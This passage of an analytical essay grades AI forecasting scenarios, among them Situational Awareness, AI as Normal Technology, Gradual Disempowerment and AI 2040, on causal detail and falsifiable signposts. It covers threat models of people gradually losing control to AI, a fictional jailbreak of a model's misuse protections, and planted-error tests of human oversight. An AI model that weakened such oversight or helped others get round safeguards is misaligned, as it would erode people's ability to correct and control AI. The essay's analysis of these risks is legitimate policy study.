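The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how well the health system would use and govern it. It kept the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It then asked the same questions about each scenario, on subjects such as the workforce, patients' experience and dependence on foreign suppliers. Staff interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, sorted the answers by theme, and used them to revise the scenarios.

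This brought the scenarios much closer to decisions the department might face, although the example doesn't include a decision. The choice of three scenarios is also questionable, because a plan to spend heavily on AI should be tested against at least one future in which AI disappoints, and the department dropped both of the slower ones. One of these was Open Frontier, in which many different groups have powerful hacking tools, a risk that should concern anyone who runs a hospital.

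Mengesha and colleagues criticise the office for exploring a wide range of possible worlds without concentrating on what a government must be able to do in them, though they allow that this exploration may be a necessary first step. They see the opposite fault in Britain's National Security Risk Assessment. It is closer to action, but it requires a likelihood for each risk and excludes emerging risks more than two years away, so it leaves out many of the threats that AI might pose.

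They also compared the crisis scenarios from their pilot with the five UK worlds. Each crisis fitted at least two of the worlds, so ministers can't dismiss it as outside the range of futures the government has described. Most of the crises fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

The office does offer methods for using its scenarios, such as choosing a preferred future and working backwards to today. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six "actions" that the office recommends to departments. Nearly all are questions, such as what would get easier or harder in a given scenario.

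The electricity regulator could answer these questions for its own decision in an afternoon. Suppose its specialists put the chance of an attack that causes a long blackout at 3 per cent in Slow Burn, 25 per cent in Open Frontier, 5 per cent in Augmented Growth, 10 per cent in Transformation Economy and 20 per cent in Take-Off. If manual operation is worth choosing over spare equipment only above 15 per cent, the regulator should prefer manual operation in Open Frontier and Take-Off, and spare equipment in the other three. It would then look for a dated signpost that distinguishes those two scenarios from the rest. The scenarios would have been useful, but the regulator would have supplied the options, the probabilities and the signpost itself.

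### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In his scenario, AI would then automate AI research and set off an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029. The United States would be racing China, and its government would start a formal project to build the technology by 2027 or 2028. He urged AI companies to protect their research secrets and model weights, which he thought would give America a lasting lead.

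In mid-2026, a reader who maintains a website about the essay's predictions graded eight of them. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open, and two were about events too far away to judge. The reader wrote down in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which few reviewers of scenarios do. However, the reader also had an interest in attracting visitors to the website, and used Claude for much of the research and drafting. In another evaluation, from March 2026, Claude did the analysis, Google's Gemini checked it twice, and a person supplied the questions and framing. Neither review was a fully independent human judgement.

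The three successes were all about inputs and test results. Aschenbrenner expected AI to outperform college graduates at much of their work by 2025 or 2026, and investment to rise towards a trillion dollars. He also expected *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods that use it, to grow by a full order of magnitude a year. Half would come from more computing power and half from better algorithms:

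10^0.5 × 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10

An audit one year after publication found this roughly right. Individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the line, which is about six months of progress at that rate of growth.

Of the eight predictions, the one marked wrong was that openly available models would fade. By mid-2026, according to the grader, the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading private ones. This error matters more than the count suggests, because Aschenbrenner's advice to lock up the weights of the best models depends on the prediction. If a rival can download a similar model half a year later, locking up the weights only delays the rival by six months.

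One reader disputed the verdict, arguing that open models are still far enough behind for an arms race to make sense, and that investors clearly expect private models to keep an advantage. The grader conceded that the prediction was not a clear miss under some interpretations, and had already promised to reopen the question if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Readers also disagreed about whether an arms race was happening. Some pointed out that the Chinese government had discouraged imports of advanced American chips, which would be surprising if China were racing to build superintelligence.

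Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast is another near miss that may look better with time. He expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion. Anthropic has since reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, more than 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That is an average annual rate of about $33 billion for one company. Because revenue was growing so fast, the rate at the end of June was probably well above that average.

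The most important open prediction is that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In mid-2026 the grader left it open because nobody had shown an AI system carrying out a whole research project by itself. The evidence has since moved in Aschenbrenner's favour. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. AI also contributed to research at the highest level in the Riemann proof, although a person worked on it too and mathematics is not AI engineering.

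*Situational Awareness* does well on signposts, and its predictions about technology have held up better than those about geopolitics. The grader admits that concrete, numerical claims are the easiest to mark, so any such scorecard underrepresents the strategic claims. An American president deciding whether to take control of AI development would learn little from the three successes, since the trends in computing power and investment could continue with or without a lasting American lead.

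### What would show *AI as Normal Technology* wrong

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

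Their argument about jobs is a chain of causes. After AI gains a new ability, companies have to build products around it, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. Each of these takes time, so the economy changes much more slowly than the technology.

It's hard to say what would refute the thesis that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that their thesis is an account of cause and effect and doesn't depend on any particular effect of AI. They call it "a very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost a tautology. They also said that people who came round to their view after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 might have misunderstood it. This is consistent with their thesis, because a poor model is little evidence of how fast organisations adopt good ones. But readers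 need to know which events would count as evidence for or against the thesis.

Narayanan is more definite in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank. He writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", and that the world has work to do on catastrophic risks but is "on track". The "over decades" claim can be tested. For example, a critic and a supporter might agree in advance that the thesis would be seriously weakened if unemployment among American office workers doubled by the end of 2028 without a recession. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't proposed this signpost, but it tests the step where they expect the delay.

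By the spring of 2026, the labour market had provided little evidence against them. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that seemed easy to automate. Anthropic's sales suggest that customers are adopting AI quickly, but companies pay for a tool well before they reorganise around it.

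Narayanan and Kapoor's rejection of a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself very rapidly, held up less well over the year. Most of the delays they describe are smaller inside an AI company, which builds the model and the tools and can change how it works without waiting for customers. The AI Futures Project's estimate that AI research is already moving 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI is therefore a more serious challenge to their view than any new model or product. The estimate is rough, and a shortage of computing power or data could still hold back faster research. But if the speed-up keeps growing, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that offices and hospitals will adopt AI slowly, yet wrong about how capable it will be when they do.

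Kapoor and Narayanan have taken account of progress in what AI can do. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help.

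Misuse needs a separate argument, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and say the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They want governments to invest in *resilience*, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on one chokepoint. Being able to run the electricity grid manually would be a good example.

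Thompson disagrees with them here. He thinks AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some models. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such measures often restrict people who have done no harm and bypass the normal lawmaking process. They add that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months.

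This dispute is difficult to settle because the same event can support both sides. For example, Mowshowitz reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, was recently able to compromise Firefox. Thompson could cite this as evidence of the danger, while Kapoor and Narayanan could cite it as evidence that restricting American companies wouldn't contain that danger. A better signpost would measure the balance between attackers and defenders, such as whether, by a given date, defenders are repairing serious flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

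Other critics object to the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but says the real issue is what AI will do to being human. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan expects AI to automate a growing share of human occupations, and argues that such a world would be highly abnormal. If "normal" includes such a world, the label excludes very little.

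### Whether *Gradual Disempowerment* can have dated signposts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people gradually lose control of their economies and governments, without any AI system attacking, escaping or seizing power. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came with being needed. Competition pushes each company and country to keep replacing people, and the losses reinforce one another because those who gain economic power can use it to shape laws and culture. Eventually people may be unable to recover control, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

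The argument has a clear mechanism but no timetable. The UK government's Transformation Economy scenario comes closest to a dated version. By 2030 in that scenario, people still give final approval to major decisions, but they override AI "less and less". Taxes on wages bring in less money, so the state depends less on its workers. In Take-Off, people almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand.

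Crisis planners can easily miss a harm of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with clear trigger events where possible, because these show when a crisis starts and where to intervene. For one of their scenarios about the concentration of power, they rated none of the capabilities on their list as indispensable. They suggest that the list may have had a gap, or that the problem may not call for an emergency response.

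A harm without a crisis can still have dated signposts if they measure the decline rather than the final catastrophe. The rate at which officials override an AI system's advice is an obvious measure with little diagnostic value, because it would also fall if the advice improved.

A more informative test would be to plant errors in the advice and count how many the officials catch. The signpost might be "By the end of 2028, officials who decide benefit claims with AI's help catch fewer than half of the planted errors." Suppose we start with a 10 per cent belief that people are losing control of such decisions. We think this result is 70 per cent likely if they are and 30 per cent likely if they aren't:

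if officials miss most of the errors: (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.21

if they catch at least half: (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.045

The estimate doubles in one case and drops by more than half in the other. If a fall in overrides were 90 per cent likely when people are losing control and 80 per cent likely when they aren't, seeing one would raise the estimate only from 10 to 11 per cent.

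A second signpost could test whether people can still make the decisions they have handed to AI. Even in the fairly positive Augmented Growth scenario, many workers depend entirely on AI and struggle when it fails. A benefits office could switch its AI off for a week each year and record how many claims its staff decide correctly. This would serve the same purpose as a timed drill for the grid's engineers.

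Someone also has to set the threshold early. If officials catch 80 per cent of the errors today and the share falls by five percentage points a year, it will reach 50 per cent in six years without any single year's result looking like an emergency. A government could commit now to a formal review if the share falls to 65 per cent, the halfway point. These signposts could show whether the first steps in the argument are happening in places where officials can still reverse them. They would not prove that humanity is losing control of its future, because a benefits office is a small part of a state.

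The lack of a crisis also weakens the argument's emotional impact. Readers can picture a blackout much more easily than a slow decline in how often civil servants disagree with a computer, and people tend to think events are less likely when they are hard to picture.

### Scenarios for Europe, and a plan for 2040

The Centre for Future Generations wrote the five scenarios in *The future of AI* for policymakers, with particular attention to the European Union. The scenarios vary in the speed of AI progress and in whether one actor or several control it, and each has two endings. The Centre states the assumptions behind each scenario before telling the story, so readers can see which assumptions have failed.

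In the scenario called Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data, investment in the United States dries up, and progress has flattened by late 2026. The scenario was right that software teams would routinely use coding agents by the middle of the year. But the Riemann proof and Anthropic's sales don't fit a plateau so far. The scenario was wrong about the timing, though progress could still stall later, and the European policies that suit a plateau might then be useful.

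This makes Plateau more useful than a vaguer story. It also has good causal detail. In its darker ending, a company releases a powerful model with protections against misuse, and a group of researchers breaks them in December 2027. Criminals then use uncensored copies to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. European officials can see an earlier point when they chose not to regulate because open models were helping them run public services without handing over sensitive data.

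AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan in the form of a scenario. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, publish all AI research, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the two countries accept a form of deterrence that threatens their AI computing power instead of their cities. The authors don't expect governments to adopt this plan, but they present its consequences as predictions of what would happen if governments did.

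*AI 2040* is written as a story because the group behind it thinks most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. This is a good test of a policy, and other advocates could use it too. As a threat scenario, though, *AI 2040* is hard to check, because its main predictions apply only if the deal happens. The same group also forecast in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If so, a deal in 2029 could come too late. The group says it wants something like the plan soon and chose dates because a story needs them, so a government should give more weight to the proposed measures than to their dates.

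### Where single stories and scenario sets go wrong

| Scenario | Internal coherence | Causal specificity | Decision-relevance | Falsifiable signposts | Emotional impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government's five | Passes | Partly passes. Causes are clear, but no British official acts. | Partly passes. Departments must add their own options. | Fails. Departments must write them. | Low |
| *Situational Awareness* | Mostly passes | Passes on technology, weaker on America's lasting lead | Passes for AI companies and the US government | Passes | High |
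| *AI as Normal Technology* | Passes | Passes on jobs, weaker on research inside AI companies | Passes. It favours resilience over restricting models. | Mostly fails | Low |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Passes | Mostly passes, without a timetable | Partly passes. It needs a named institution. | Fails as written, but could be repaired | Low |
| CFG's Plateau | Passes | Passes | Partly passes, mainly for European officials | Passes, and one has failed to appear | Moderate |
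| *AI 2040* | Mostly passes, with a doubtful date | Mostly passes | Passes for the American and Chinese governments | Passes only if governments adopt the plan | Moderate, and hopeful |

Single stories and scenario sets tend to fail in opposite ways. A single story has to specify what happens and when, so readers can catch mistakes, as they did with Aschenbrenner's prediction about open models. But it doesn't show them how their plans would do if events took another course. The UK's scenarios show officials several courses, but it is almost impossible for the set to be wrong, because it includes one scenario where progress slows and another where it takes off.

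Scenarios can be specific enough to check and still cover a range of outcomes. Plateau, one of CFG's set, included a dated claim that failed, so readers can now give it less weight than the other scenarios. AI 2027 is a single story with two endings, so readers can compare the outcomes of at least one choice. The sets are vague mainly because they are meant to stay useful to many departments for several years. A set with three dated signposts for each scenario would still cover a wide range.

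*AI as Normal Technology* and *Gradual Disempowerment* have very different outlooks, but both make arguments about how AI changes institutions, and both are more convincing about the mechanism than about the speed. Both also include a step in which organisations hand over work to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect this handover to be slow and people to keep control, while in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to keep pushing it forward. The planted-error test would be informative about both papers.

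A fair reader could disagree with several of these verdicts. Someone who judged the UK scenarios by the health department's version would score them higher on decision-relevance, because the office never meant the general version to settle a particular policy. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that nobody should grade a causal framework like a list of forecasts, and that unemployment figures over several years are a better test than anything that happened in 2026. One reader of *Situational Awareness* thought that a revenue forecast off by less than a factor of two was not bad at all.

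The score for *Situational Awareness* also depends on which predictions the reader thinks matter. Three of the four that the grader could settle were right or on track, which is a good record for an essay about a fast-moving technology. But a minister who mainly wants to know whether stronger security at AI companies would keep powerful models away from rivals should give most weight to the fourth, which was neither.
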